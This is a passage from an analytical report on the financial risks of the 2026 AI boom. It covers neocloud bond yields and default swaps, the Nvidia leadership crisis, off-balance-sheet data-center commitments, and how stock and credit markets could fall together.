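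The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt implies a somewhat higher default rate. It reached about 1,200 basis points in mid-October, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). Dividing 12 percentage points by 0.6 gives 20% a year, and the five-year formula used for Oracle gives 63%. *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026) cites Reuters for a "nearly 63%" chance of default within five years. That figure appears to come from the same calculation, based on the market price rather than a study of CoreWeave's accounts.

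As with Oracle's swaps, these rates overstate the defaults investors expect, because part of the spread pays them for bearing the risk. Bond buyers also want extra yield for holding something that may be hard to sell in a bad week, and for taking on more AI debt when they already own plenty. The next table shows how much the estimated default rate depends on the size of these premiums and on the assumed loss.

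| Loss in a default | Default rate if the whole 10 points covers expected losses | If half of it does |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% a year | 12.5% a year |
| 60% | 17% a year | 8% a year |
| 80% | 12.5% a year | 6% a year |

For CoreWeave's unsecured bonds the bottom row may be the most realistic, since the project lenders have first claim on the chips and contracts.

The wider market shows roughly how large the error is. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026) put the average high-yield bond yield at 8.41% on 14 October, a spread of about 3.4 points. The same rule implies a default rate of 5.7% a year from that spread, but only about 4% of high-yield companies have defaulted each year over the long run. Scaling CoreWeave's 17% down in the same proportion gives about 12%. That is still several times the historical rate for bonds with its ratings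 (B1 from Moody's and B from S&P), so investors saw a serious risk of default.

### Nebius and the price of a convertible bond

Nebius, an AI cloud company based in Amsterdam, has borrowed heavily through convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for a fixed number of the company's shares instead of being repaid in cash. Investors accept low interest in return for this option, so the price of a convertible depends on both its value as an ordinary bond and the value of the option to take shares.

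A five-year convertible bond might have a face value of $1,000, pay 1% interest and be exchangeable for ten shares. (These are round numbers, not the terms of a Nebius bond.) If the shares rise to $120, the holder can exchange the bond for $1,200 of stock. If they fall to $40, the right to exchange is worth very little and the holder is left with an ordinary bond paying 1%. That bond would be worth about $707, or 71 cents on the dollar, if it were priced to yield 8.41%, the average for high-yield bonds in October.

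A buyer at face value would have lost 29% even though nobody thought the company was more likely to fail than an average high-yield borrower. Nebius convertibles at 70 cents are therefore much weaker evidence of distress than CoreWeave's ordinary bonds at 80. A price of 70 cents would be alarming if the same convertible had only two years to run, because it would then yield about 21%.

The 70-cent price appears in a blog post of 17 November, *Nvidia’s financing pullback puts the AI debt boom in the spotlight* (Mark, 2026). The post links to a Reuters analysis of the turmoil at Nvidia but does not identify the bond or the figures that came from Reuters. The price is less reliable than CoreWeave's yield, which several outlets reported independently of the post.

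A low share price eventually hurts the company, because bondholders who would have taken shares will want cash when the bond falls due. Nebius would then have to repay in cash a debt it had hoped to settle in shares. CoreWeave, which raised about $4.2 billion from convertibles in the third quarter alone, would face the same problem.

### The crisis at Nvidia

Nvidia sells chips to neoclouds and helps them pay. By its July quarter, it had disclosed up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments to support new data centers, according to a count by The Information cited in Parekh's *Nvidia’s $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* (2026). One agreement obliges Nvidia to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity through 2032. When Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November, amid a scandal over his personal life, investors had reason to ask whether a successor would keep taking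 such risks.

Mark presents the resignation as the reason neocloud bonds had plunged. The dates do not support that.

| Date in 2026 | Event | CoreWeave's unsecured debt |
|---|---|---|
| June | CoreWeave sells the 2032 bond | Yield 9.675% |
| 14 October | Second day of heavy selling | Yield above 15% |
| 6 November | | Yield above 16% |
| 12 November | Huang resigns | |
| 17 November | | Yield close to 15% |
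| 23 November | Nvidia's board reinstates Huang | |
| 25 November | | Default swap at 1,314 basis points |

The yield passed 15% four weeks before Huang resigned. *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026) cites a CNBC reading of more than 16% on 6 November, also before the resignation. Yields quoted on different days may belong to different bonds, so the apparent improvement by 17 November may not be real. An improvement was plausible, though, because CoreWeave had raised its revenue forecast and ruled out new unsecured bonds on 10 November. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports both announcements and a rise of more than 5% in the company's shares in late trading.

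Nvidia's signed contracts also stay in force when its chief executive changes. It would still have to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity, and with quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion it could afford to. Huang's departure did cast doubt on support that Nvidia had not yet promised, which matters most to neoclouds planning their next data centers.

Croucher (2026) reported in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that Huang's return lifted Nvidia's shares, which had lost 23% the week before. The effect on neocloud debt is harder to trace. Two days after the return, insuring CoreWeave's debt cost about 10% more than in mid-October. The price may have been even higher while Huang was away, but his return did not restore lenders' confidence to what it had been before October. Croucher argues that one company's crisis cannot explain the repricing of a whole market, and points to Treasury yields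 near 5% and a Federal Reserve that was still raising interest rates. That seems right, at least for CoreWeave.

### Contagion or discrimination

Lenders were distinguishing between neoclouds before the trouble began. In September CoreWeave was paying 5.5 percentage points over the benchmark rate on a loan while Nebius paid 2.5, according to Insider Monkey's *CoreWeave Pays SOFR +5.5%. Nebius Pays +2.5%*. Differences in collateral may account for part of the gap. In early November insuring CoreWeave's debt cost about eight times as much as insuring Nvidia's. 鲍's *股债双杀”的CoreWeave* quotes Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank as saying in October that the cost of financing AI was not a problem overall but that worrying signs had appeared at the edges.

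Other data-center bonds lost value too. 鲍 reports that bonds linked to Tract Capital, Prime Data Centers and Cipher Digital fell to their lowest prices since issue in the same week, and that the average high-yield data-center bond fell from about 101 to about 95 cents on the dollar, a modest loss compared with CoreWeave's. Investors' opinions also changed quickly. Stan (2026) reports in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* that Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of high-yield bonds in June at 7%, compared with 10% the previous November, for a data center that CoreWeave would use. Treating the June price as a final judgment on neoclouds would have proved wrong within four months, and the same caution applies to the October price.

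Neoclouds are also too small for their losses alone to hurt the largest borrowers much. 虎嗅网 puts the combined debt of Nebius, IREN, TeraWulf and similar companies at more than $58.9 billion. Even if all of it were public debt, it would be about 5% of the $1.1 trillion the Fed counted for advanced computing.

The better reason to treat CoreWeave as an early warning is that it shares customers with larger borrowers. If OpenAI could not pay for the computing power it has ordered, both CoreWeave and Oracle would lose income, and CoreWeave's bonds would probably fall first because it has little cash to spare. Neoclouds short of money would also order fewer chips, which would reduce Nvidia's sales. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, which Mark quotes, 31% named a credit event at an AI hyperscaler as the biggest risk to markets.

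Evidence up to early December suggests that investors were mostly distinguishing between borrowers. They charged far more for unsecured debt from companies that had to keep borrowing, but were still willing to discuss lending against good contracts at half the rate. This is a warning for Oracle, which also spends more than it earns and relies on OpenAI, but it is weak evidence about Microsoft or Alphabet. CoreWeave's planned contract-backed loan is a fairly good test of whether lenders still trust the customers behind the contracts. A rate close to 7.5% would suggest that they do, while 10% or more would suggest that their doubts have spread from the neoclouds to the companies that rent from them.

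## AI commitments that do not appear as debt

Bond yields and default swaps put a price on money that companies have already borrowed. Technology companies have also promised to pay for data centers, chips and electricity for years to come, and most of those promises do not count as debt. These binding future payments, which include guarantees and leases that have not begun, are called off-balance-sheet commitments. At seven large companies, they totaled more than $3 trillion in mid-2026, nearly four times the companies' debt of about $800 billion. Bond totals leave out these commitments, which are not equivalent to the same amount of debt.

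### What the companies have promised

| Form | The company's promise | When it reaches the company's balance sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Lease not yet begun | To rent a building for years once it is finished | When the building is ready for use |
| Take-or-pay contract | To pay for computing power, chips or electricity whether or not it uses them | As the supplier delivers |
| Residual value guarantee | To make up the difference if a building or chip is worth less than a set amount | Mainly when a payment becomes likely |

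If a company signs a lease in 2026 on a data center that will open in 2028, the developer can use the lease to borrow against the rent immediately, but nothing appears on the company's balance sheet for two years. Puga and five colleagues call such commitments "debt-like in economic terms" in the European Central Bank's box on AI debt, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*.

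The developer is often a special-purpose company, which exists only to own one project and borrow for it. If outside investors control the developer, the technology company that rents the building does not have to record the developer's debt. The Federal Reserve found that these arrangements let companies with strong credit support weaker projects "without having an immediate, direct effect" on their own balance sheets, according to Lichtenberg's article on its report.

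### Hyperion, from the investors to Meta

A joint venture is building Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data center in Louisiana. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the venture, and Meta owns the rest. Bond investors supplied most of the money in October 2025, buying A+ rated bonds that yielded 6.58%. Lichtenberg notes that this structure kept the full debt off Meta's balance sheet.

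The venture spends the money on construction, Meta rents the finished campus, and the rent pays the bondholders. Under the terms Meta announced at the time, the first lease lasts four years, with options to extend. A four-year lease would not satisfy bondholders lending for decades, so Meta also guaranteed the campus's value, up to a cap, for the first 16 years of operation.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the rent is $2.5 billion a year and Meta guarantees that the campus will be worth $22 billion at the end of the fourth year. If Meta leaves then and the campus is worth $15 billion, Meta pays the $7 billion difference on top of the $10 billion in rent it has already paid. If the campus is worth $22 billion or more, Meta owes nothing further.

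The bondholders are therefore relying mostly on Meta, even though Meta is not the borrower. They still charged about one percentage point more than the yield of about 5.6% on the 30-year bonds Meta sold the same month. On $27 billion, the difference comes to some $270 million a year, which is roughly the price of keeping the debt off Meta's books and having the right to leave early.

A company's total commitments can exceed the cost of the project they support. Meta promised $10 billion of rent and guaranteed up to $22 billion for a campus that cost $27 billion. It would have to pay the full $32 billion only if the campus became worthless.

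### What the Fed's estimates cover

The Fed's November 2026 report was its first with a separate section on borrowing for data centers. The seven companies are five hyperscalers and the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom.

| Estimate | What it covers | Why it needs care |
|---|---|---|
| About $800 billion | Debt on the seven companies' balance sheets | Includes borrowing unrelated to AI |
| Over $1 trillion | The seven companies' leases that have not begun | Adds up rent due over many years |
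| Over $2 trillion | Their take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees | Counts guarantees at the most they could cost |
| Close to $1 trillion | The largest US banks' exposure to AI finance | Measures what lenders could lose, not what technology companies owe |

The second and third rows make up the $3 trillion. The Fed warns that these figures are undiscounted, meaning that a dollar due in 2040 counts as much as a dollar due tomorrow. Debt does not work that way, because a company that borrows $100 records $100 and leaves out the interest it will pay later. To compare the two, an analyst has to work out what the future payments are worth today:

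Present value = yearly payment × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ r

If the $1 trillion of rent were due in equal parts over 15 years, it would come to $66.7 billion a year. At an interest rate of 6%, those payments would be worth about $650 billion today, or about $575 billion if the first payment were a further two years away. The 15 years and the 6% are assumptions, but any reasonable choice gives a present value considerably below $1 trillion.

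Adding bank exposure to the companies' commitments would count some money twice. For example, a bank might lend $1 billion to a special-purpose company, which builds a data center and leases it to Microsoft for $1.5 billion over ten years. The bank has $1 billion of exposure and Microsoft has $1.5 billion of commitments, but the special-purpose company uses Microsoft's rent to repay the loan, so a total of $2.5 billion would count the repayment money twice.

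Commitments also turn into debt. A company that has agreed to buy $5 billion of chips may sell $5 billion of bonds to pay for them on delivery. Its debt goes up and its commitments go down by the same amount, so a reader who looks only at its debt would think it had taken on a new obligation.

The ECB's estimate for the same quarter is higher, at more than $4 trillion. It covers the Fed's seven companies and Anthropic. The two central banks used different methods, so the extra $1 trillion cannot be attributed to Anthropic. Nor can the two totals be added together. Both estimates leave out OpenAI and CoreWeave, whose commitments are large relative to their income, so they understate the AI industry's total commitments.

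### Where the lenders are

Much of the money for special-purpose companies comes from private credit, loans that investment funds and insurers make directly instead of buying bonds on a public market. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, described private credit's role as "rapidly increasing". These loans rarely change hands, so they have no daily price like the one that exposed the doubts about CoreWeave. A fund can keep valuing a loan close to its face value until the borrower misses a payment.

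The Fed found that the riskier portions of data-center debt belong to high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private lenders. Business development companies are American funds that lend to smaller businesses, and many of them raise money from individuals. Yicai, reporting on the Fed's findings, said some were already under strain, with lower prices, limits on withdrawals and more money leaving than arriving. The strain had causes besides AI, but it leaves these lenders less able to absorb AI losses.

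Banks are exposed directly and through these funds. The Fed's figure of nearly $1 trillion covers only the largest American banks. It includes loans to technology companies, to developers and special-purpose companies, to private credit funds, and to utilities that take part in financing AI. Some of these borrowers are very safe and others are fairly risky. The Fed still judged the banking system sound, and EconoTimes notes that the Fed's annual stress tests cover these exposures.

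Europe's direct exposure is smaller. The ECB does not expect a fall in AI assets to hurt euro area banks materially in a direct way, but warns that losses could reach them through funds and insurers. It raised the same concern in May, saying private credit could become "a channel that amplifies financial stress", according to Asia Business Daily's *ECB*. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", though it found that the autumn's market swings had spread little between markets.

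### Whether banks were shedding AI loans

In November several reports gave the impression that banks were getting rid of AI loans. At least a month earlier, an article on the French technology site Developpez, *Les banques tentent désormais de se débarrasser de la dette*, had described banks as trying to offload data-center debt before the bubble burst. The banks' actions and plans varied a good deal.

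| Bank and month in 2026 | Amount | Method | Does the bank keep the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group led by Morgan Stanley, August | $15 billion | Replace the loan with bonds | No, if the bonds sell |
| Barclays, October | Over $10 billion | Buy insurance against default | Yes |
| JPMorgan and Citigroup, November | Not published | Pay investors to take part of the risk | Yes |
| BBVA, November | About $547 million | Discuss a similar transfer of risk | Probably |
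| HSBC, reported in November | $300 million | Sell at a loss | No |

The Morgan Stanley loan is for a data center in Hubbard, Texas, that Google supports and Anthropic will rent. *Bankernas AI-larm* (Colliander, 2026) presents the plan as a sign that Wall Street no longer wants such debt on its own books. That may be so, but the plan is ordinary. Banks often finance construction with a loan they intend to replace with bonds, and they usually share large loans with other lenders from the start (syndication). They run into trouble when they can't find buyers for the debt.

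SnipVote's *Banks are now trying to offload the AI data center debt* (2026) reports that banks had been unable for more than six months to pass on $38 billion of debt for sites in Texas and Wisconsin that Oracle rents. The page is an AI-written summary, and some of its information is old, since it quotes a price for Oracle's default swaps well below the July level. The claim is plausible but needs a better source.

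Barclays was looking for insurers to cover its data-center loans, Claims Journal reported in *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt* (2026). JPMorgan and Citigroup planned to use a synthetic risk transfer, in which a bank keeps its loans and pays investors to bear some of the losses. This protects the bank well against a few bad loans but poorly against a general collapse. For example, if investors agree to cover the first $80 million of losses on $1 billion of data-center loans, the bank loses nothing when the loans lose $50 million, but it loses $120 million when they lose $200 million.

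EconoTimes' *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers* (2026) reports that the two banks wanted to make room for more AI lending, and that banks commonly adjust their books at the end of the year. Both points are evidence against a retreat from AI. They are only partly reassuring, because when a bank insures old AI loans to make new ones, the financial system ends up with more AI debt.

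HSBC's is the only completed sale in the table. It received about 85 cents on the dollar for its share of the financing of a data center linked to Oracle, a loss of about $45 million. Most of the $1 trillion of US bank exposure is to stronger borrowers, so applying the same 15% discount to all of it, for a loss of $150 billion, would likely overstate the risk. The November claim is therefore mostly wrong if it means that banks had sold their AI loans. They were mainly trying to insure them, and in some cases to replace them with bonds as planned.

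### How circular financing works

Circular financing is an arrangement in which a supplier funds or guarantees the customers who buy its products. The following example uses invented numbers.

1. A chipmaker pays $10 billion for shares in an AI developer.
2. The developer agrees to rent $10 billion of computing power from a cloud company over the next year.
3. The cloud company borrows against that contract and buys $8 billion of chips from the chipmaker.
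4. The chipmaker reports $8 billion of sales, and the cloud company reports $10 billion of future revenue.
5. Investors see strong demand and pay more for the developer's shares, so the chipmaker also reports a profit on its stake.

The sale is real, and the developer uses the chips. But the chipmaker has paid out $10 billion and received $8 billion back, so in effect it has exchanged its chips and $2 billion in cash for shares in a customer. Whether that was a good bargain depends on what the shares turn out to be worth.

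The important figure is the developer's revenue from its own customers. If they pay it $4 billion toward the $10 billion bill, only $4 billion of the cloud company's orders comes from demand by people who use AI, and investors have to supply the other $6 billion. If investors stop, the developer can afford only $4 billion of computing power. The cloud company then loses 60% of the revenue it expected and still owes its lenders for the chips.

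Puga and colleagues argue that these deals "inflate the expected revenues of both the chipmaker and the service provider". They add that gains on stakes in Anthropic have contributed to the "other income" of Alphabet and Amazon, both of which also sell computing power to Anthropic. Anyone valuing those two companies by their profits should exclude these gains, because a fall in Anthropic's share price would reverse them.

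#### A guarantee that costs most at the worst time

Guarantees can be circular in the same way, even when no one buys shares. Yicai reported that the Fed found chipmakers often guarantee the future value of their chips, which helps AI companies borrow to buy them. Suppose a supplier sells chips for $5 billion and guarantees that they will resell for $3 billion after three years. The buyer's lender can then safely leave $3 billion of the loan unpaid until then.

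If the buyer fails and the chips fetch $1 billion, the supplier pays the other $2 billion, so the lender gets its money back in full. But used chips are cheap only when there are too many of them, and customers who can get them cheaply buy fewer new ones, so the supplier loses sales at the same time as it has to pay the lender. In the table below, the supplier earns 50 cents of profit on each dollar of new sales.

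| | Used chips fetch $3.5 billion | Used chips fetch $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of new chips | $20 billion | $14 billion |
| Profit on those sales | $10 billion | $7 billion |
| Payment under the guarantee | None | $2 billion |
| Profit left | $10 billion | $5 billion |

Sales fall by 30%, but profit falls by half. An accountant who saw a one-in-ten chance of having to pay might value the guarantee at $200 million. That would be a fair average, but it leaves out that the payment always comes in a bad year, and that a supplier with many such guarantees would have to pay on most of them at once.

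Nvidia is large enough to absorb substantial losses on its support for customers. The full $164.5 billion of support it had disclosed is less than five months of its recent revenue, but much of that revenue comes from the customers it supports.

### The comparison with 2008, and the reply to it

The ECB's box lists five similarities with the years before the 2008 crisis. Companies have debt-like obligations that do not appear as debt, and some of their revenue comes from customers they finance. Bond investors may not believe the credit ratings. Some loans will last longer than the equipment they paid for, and borrowing is building up outside the banks.

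Lichtenberg compares the first of these to Citigroup, which in December 2007 took $49 billion of assets from its off-balance-sheet vehicles onto its own books to prevent forced sales. Those vehicles had relied on short-term loans, and they ran out of money within months when lenders refused to renew them. Hyperion's bondholders, by contrast, cannot ask for their money back early. The ECB therefore expects a slower process. If earnings disappointed, the debt for the buildout "would gradually be recognised on balance sheets", which would worsen leverage and lower credit ratings.

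This difference in funding is one of the better arguments for calm. Slok (2026), in a paper for the ECB's annual forum, argues that pension funds and insurers suit data centers better than banks do, because a building with a 20-year life matches a pension fund's 20-year obligations. Slok is chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm whose large private credit business gives it an interest in that conclusion. The reasoning is sound for Hyperion, where the investors' money pays for buildings, power and cooling. It is much weaker for chips, which make up most of the cost of an AI campus and may lose their value in a few years.

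The commitments are also spread over time. If the $3 trillion fell due evenly over ten years, the seven companies would pay $300 billion a year. The data-center builders in the St. Louis Fed paper had operating cash flow of about $790 billion a year, so companies of that size could pay that much, and some of the payments would replace spending they already make. But the builders were investing nearly all of that cash in 2026, and Oracle has far less to spare than Microsoft or Alphabet.

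Contracts with the customers these commitments are meant to serve can also reduce the risk, but only if the customers can pay, and the contracts may end before the commitments do. A cloud company that rents a building for 15 years and has a customer for five must find ten more years of business. It also needs the first customer to stay solvent, and several of these companies depend on OpenAI for that.

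Some commitments are easier to escape than their totals suggest. Meta can leave Hyperion after four years, though it must then honor its guarantee, and a company with too much computing power can rent it to someone else. In the autumn of 2026, even old chips were renting at high prices, so a single company that had ordered too much would have lost little. But if several companies cut back in the same year, they would compete for renters, and rents would fall just as the guarantees came due.

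## Whether the two markets could fall together

The NOWnews warning that two bubbles could burst together could mean that one piece of bad news might lower share prices and AI bond prices at the same time, or that a fall in one market might cause a further fall in the other. The second would be more dangerous because prices could keep dropping after the original news had passed.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose disappointing AI revenue lowers share prices by 10% and AI bond prices by 4%. If neither market affects the other, the falls stop there. Now suppose that each 1% fall in bonds costs shares another 0.5%, and each 1% fall in shares costs bonds another 0.2%. If S and B are the total falls in percent, then:

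S = 10 + 0.5B

B = 4 + 0.2S

Solving the two equations gives a fall of 13.3% in shares and 6.7% in bonds. Both markets fall with or without the link, so a joint drop does not show that the fall in one is contributing to the fall in the other. On 4 December, for example, Oracle's shares fell and the price of insuring its debt rose after reports of weak revenue at OpenAI, which are enough to explain both moves.

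Margin debt affects bonds only indirectly. An ordinary margin account holds mainly shares, so a margin call leads to sales of shares rather than Oracle's bonds. Losses can spread between the two markets only through companies that need to raise money or through investors who own both shares and bonds.

### Higher interest rates

The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds reached 5% on 14 September 2026, for the first time in almost three years, 证券时报 reported. Two days later the Federal Reserve raised its policy rate, which governs the cost of overnight loans between banks, to a range of 3.75% to 4%. All 12 voting members backed the increase (Rogers, 2026, *Fed under Warsh hands down unanimous September rate decision*). It was the first increase in three years, and the Fed expected no cuts through 2027 (Roytburg, 2026, *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike, the first in three*). Inflation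 was well above the Fed's 2% target, partly because of high energy prices (Revell, 2026, *Federal Reserve hikes interest rates for first time since 2023*).

On 12 November Yicai reported that Wall Street had hurriedly raised its forecasts, and that the Fed might raise rates twice by early 2027. The Fed's rate-setting committee was not due to make its next decision until 9 December.

Higher rates are the clearest example of a shared cause. They lower the price of existing bonds, as the duration rule describes, and they also lower the value of shares. One simple model treats a share's price as the value today of all its future payments. If those payments grow at a steady rate g and investors require a return of r, then:

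Price = next year's payment ÷ (r − g)

A rise in Treasury yields should hurt the shares of AI companies more than those of food companies, even if nobody's opinion of AI has changed, because investors expect AI companies to grow quickly. Suppose a share will pay $1 next year, and higher yields lift its required return from 9% to 9.5%. If the payments grow by 2% a year, the price falls from $14.29 to $13.33, a loss of 6.7%. If they grow by 6% a year, it falls from $33.33 to $28.57, a loss of 14.3%.

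Share prices were also vulnerable to higher interest rates. In July the S&P 500 stood at 20.5 times expected profits, so $100 of shares represented about $4.88 of expected profit a year. By mid-September, $100 of ten-year Treasury bonds paid about $5 a year. The comparison does not prove that shares were overpriced, because profits can grow while a bond's interest is fixed. But according to Yicai's summary of the Fed's November report, the extra return investors demanded for holding shares was near the bottom of its historical range.

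Ruchir Sharma, chairman of the investment firm Rockefeller International, warned in a Financial Times column that the AI bubble might burst when the ten-year yield "decisively" broke through 5%, the top of its range since the dot-com bust. 证券时报 summarized the column in September. The yield briefly passed 5.30% on 14 October and was 5.02% on 4 December. Because the threshold doesn't specify how far or for how long the yield must exceed 5%, it is hard to tell whether the November fall bears out Sharma's warning.

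The timing only moderately supports the interest-rate explanation. An index of chip shares fell 6% in early trading on 14 September, but the S&P 500 was down just 0.57%. Anthropic had just called for slower development of advanced AI, which analysts at Zheshang Securities expected to hurt AI hardware companies in the short term. The S&P 500 then set its record in October, while yields were still around 5%. Higher rates probably made expensive shares more vulnerable, but rates alone did not bring those shares down.

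Higher rates also reduce new lending. According to *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, part of the Federal Reserve's May 2026 report, rising rates increase companies' debt costs, especially for those that must soon refinance, and lower the market value of lenders' fixed-rate assets. Lenders with losses on those assets may then offer less credit. An AI company could therefore find it harder to borrow because its lender had lost money on government bonds.

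AI borrowing may be one reason interest rates are high. The Bank of England said the scale of AI financing might be "contributing to upward pressure on global real interest rates", according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank estimated that hyperscalers, chipmakers and data-center operators together were borrowing more in the bond market than the governments of some large advanced economies, including the UK.

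Lower interest rates could limit a collapse. If AI companies stopped building, they would borrow less, which would ease some of the upward pressure on rates. Frightened investors also tend to buy government bonds, which pushes Treasury yields down and supports the bonds of companies that are unlikely to default. Microsoft's bonds might gain value in a crash caused by disappointment with AI, even as CoreWeave's became almost worthless. Rates would fall less if energy prices kept inflation high.

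### From dearer credit to lower share prices

A rise in the cost of credit could hurt shares even if Treasury yields did not change. AI companies would have to cut spending on data centers, their suppliers would earn less, and investors would pay less for the suppliers' shares. The evidence is strong for the early steps in this sequence and weaker for the later ones.

Yields on CoreWeave's and Oracle's bonds show that borrowing had become more expensive for the weaker borrowers by November. The higher cost had not yet led them to announce large spending cuts, and CoreWeave was seeking cheaper loans so that it could keep building. Dow Jones reported that the Bank of England expected AI companies to need even more financing in 2027.

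Investors increasingly wanted companies to restrain their spending. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, up from 30% in October. Коммерсантъ's *Bank of America* (2026) reported that 42% wanted companies to strengthen their balance sheets, 33% wanted them to return money to shareholders, and only 16% wanted more investment. That was the lowest share since May 2020, according to HedgeCo Insights' *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026).

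A cut in hyperscalers' spending could quickly reduce suppliers' sales. The five largest hyperscalers were on course to spend about $800 billion in 2026. If they spent 10% less and two-thirds of the reduction fell on computing equipment, suppliers would lose about $53 billion of orders. At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia's revenue is about $463 billion a year, so it would lose 11.5% of its sales if it bore the whole loss.

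Nvidia's shares would probably fall by more than 11.5%, because investors would also expect slower growth. If profit fell by the same 11.5% as sales and investors paid 20 times profit instead of 25, the share price would fall by 29% (0.885 × 20 ÷ 25 = 0.708).

The largest technology companies have enough weight in the S&P 500 to pull it into a correction. *How Vulnerable Are US Financial Markets?* (Moyo, 2026) put the share of the seven biggest at nearly one-third in July. A 30% fall in those seven would lower the index by about 10% even if every other share held its price. The paper also warned that disappointing results or forecasts from one major AI company could set off selling across the market. On 10 November, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, similarly said that poor returns on AI could trigger a large correction (EconoTimes, *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI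 Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction*, 2026).

Spending cuts need not hurt shares and bonds alike, however.

| If a hyperscaler cuts its data-center spending | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The hyperscaler's own bonds | Gain, because it keeps more cash and sells fewer new bonds |
| The hyperscaler's own shares | Uncertain, because investors get more cash now but perhaps less growth |
| Chipmakers' shares | Fall |
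| Neoclouds' unsecured bonds | Fall if the hyperscaler also rents less computing power |

The effect on bonds also depends on why a hyperscaler cuts spending, so the 52% who expected a cut were not predicting a fall in hyperscaler bonds. The bonds could lose value too if the company spends less because customers do not want the computing power, but lenders have little to fear if the reason is that shareholders want dividends.

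### From share losses back to credit

Falling share prices can hurt the credit market by forcing investors to sell other assets, such as bonds. Hedge funds are the most likely to spread losses this way because they borrow heavily and often own several kinds of asset.

Imagine a fund that has $10 billion of its investors' money and borrows another $20 billion, then puts half of the $30 billion into shares and half into corporate bonds. Its lenders allow it at most $3 of assets for each dollar of capital, so it is already at the limit. If shares fall 20%, the fund loses $3 billion, leaving $27 billion of assets and $7 billion of capital. It can now hold only $21 billion of assets, so it has to sell $6 billion. If it does not want to sell shares at the low price, it may sell $6 billion of bonds, even though nothing has happened to the companies that issued them.

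According to Dow Jones, the Bank of England found in November that some hedge funds had amplified recent market moves by reducing their borrowing, but without much effect on broader markets. The Bank said that in a more severe shock, losses on shares could lead global investors to sell in other markets, including government bonds. Its July report had already noted a significant rise in hedge funds' borrowing to buy shares, which exposes the prime brokers that lend to them.

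A comparable case occurred in government debt. According to the Bank of England's November report, hedge funds' sales contributed to higher yields on French government bonds, though politics and public finances also played a part. The effect on other countries' bonds was limited. This suggests that leveraged funds can worsen a fall in a market where they are losing money without always spreading it to other markets.

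Leveraged ETFs add to the fall in shares, the first half of this sequence. The Bank of England's *Opening remarks* (July 2026) describes these funds as small compared with ordinary ETFs but able to amplify price moves. It also compares the conditions to those before the sell-off of summer 2024. The funds trade shares, or contracts linked to them, so their sales affect AI bonds only if other investors are losing money in both markets.

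#### When a low share price makes borrowing harder

Companies can also raise money by selling new shares, and lenders prefer companies that can. A company worth $100 billion that needs $10 billion has to issue new shares equal to 10% of its existing shares. If its share price halves, it has to issue 20%. Existing shareholders will resist, so the company may have to borrow more just when lenders have less confidence in it. Neoclouds would be affected first because they have relied on convertible bonds, which become harder to sell when investors doubt that the shares will rise.

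This last link had not broken by early December. Investors gave Anthropic's stock market debut a strong welcome on 19 November, during the worst week of the fall, when the companies in the Nasdaq composite lost more than $4 trillion in value, according to Dow Jones. One very popular company is an easy test of investors' appetite, but its debut shows that the market for new AI shares had not closed.

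### What officials warned about

Before its November report, the Fed surveyed 23 contacts at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms in September and October. Lichtenberg reported that 87% named AI as a significant risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring survey. A broad fall in the prices of risky assets came next, at 52%. Those percentages represent 20 and 12 people, and one different answer would have moved either figure by more than four percentage points.

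The 87% would include anyone worried only about AI-assisted hackers, so it does not mean that 20 people expected AI debt to collapse. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) explained that the contacts' concerns included cyberattacks, complex financing and the possibility that slower AI profits would cause a broad fall in shares. The rise from 50% is still large enough to show that concern had grown, and the survey took place before the steepest losses.

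Fed governor Michael Barr said in Milan on 16 November that complicated AI financing can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides", Lichtenberg reported. If one of ten similar funds holds bad data-center loans and investors can't tell which, they have reason to take money out of all ten, and the nine sound funds may then have to sell good assets. Barr was also concerned that commitments outside the companies' balance sheets could magnify losses if investments lost value, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

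Barr's argument is one of the better reasons to think trouble could spread from weak AI borrowers to strong ones. But much of the speech was about the use of AI, which has little to do with bonds. According to Reuters, Barr also warned that trading models might copy one another and that AI agents moving customers' deposits could speed up a bank run.

The ECB came closer to describing a joint fall in its November review. It warned that funds, insurers and other investors outside the banking system were vulnerable to "correlated valuation losses", meaning losses on several kinds of asset at once. An insurer that owned AI shares, AI bonds and government bonds might find that none of them offset losses on the others.

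The Bank of England gave the broadest warning on 26 November, saying that AI financing, high government debt and higher interest rates together "heighten the risk that multiple vulnerabilities crystallise simultaneously". This is close to the NOWnews claim, but the Bank was not writing about US margin debt and did not say that a joint fall was likely.

Central banks publish such reports so that banks and regulators can prepare for bad outcomes, including unlikely ones. Fed chair Kevin Warsh said on 16 November that staff were modeling several futures for AI, from a growth boom to a disappointment, according to Lichtenberg. Agreement among the three central banks is good evidence that AI shares, AI debt and lenders are linked, but little evidence of how soon anything will happen.

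### How to read the fund manager survey

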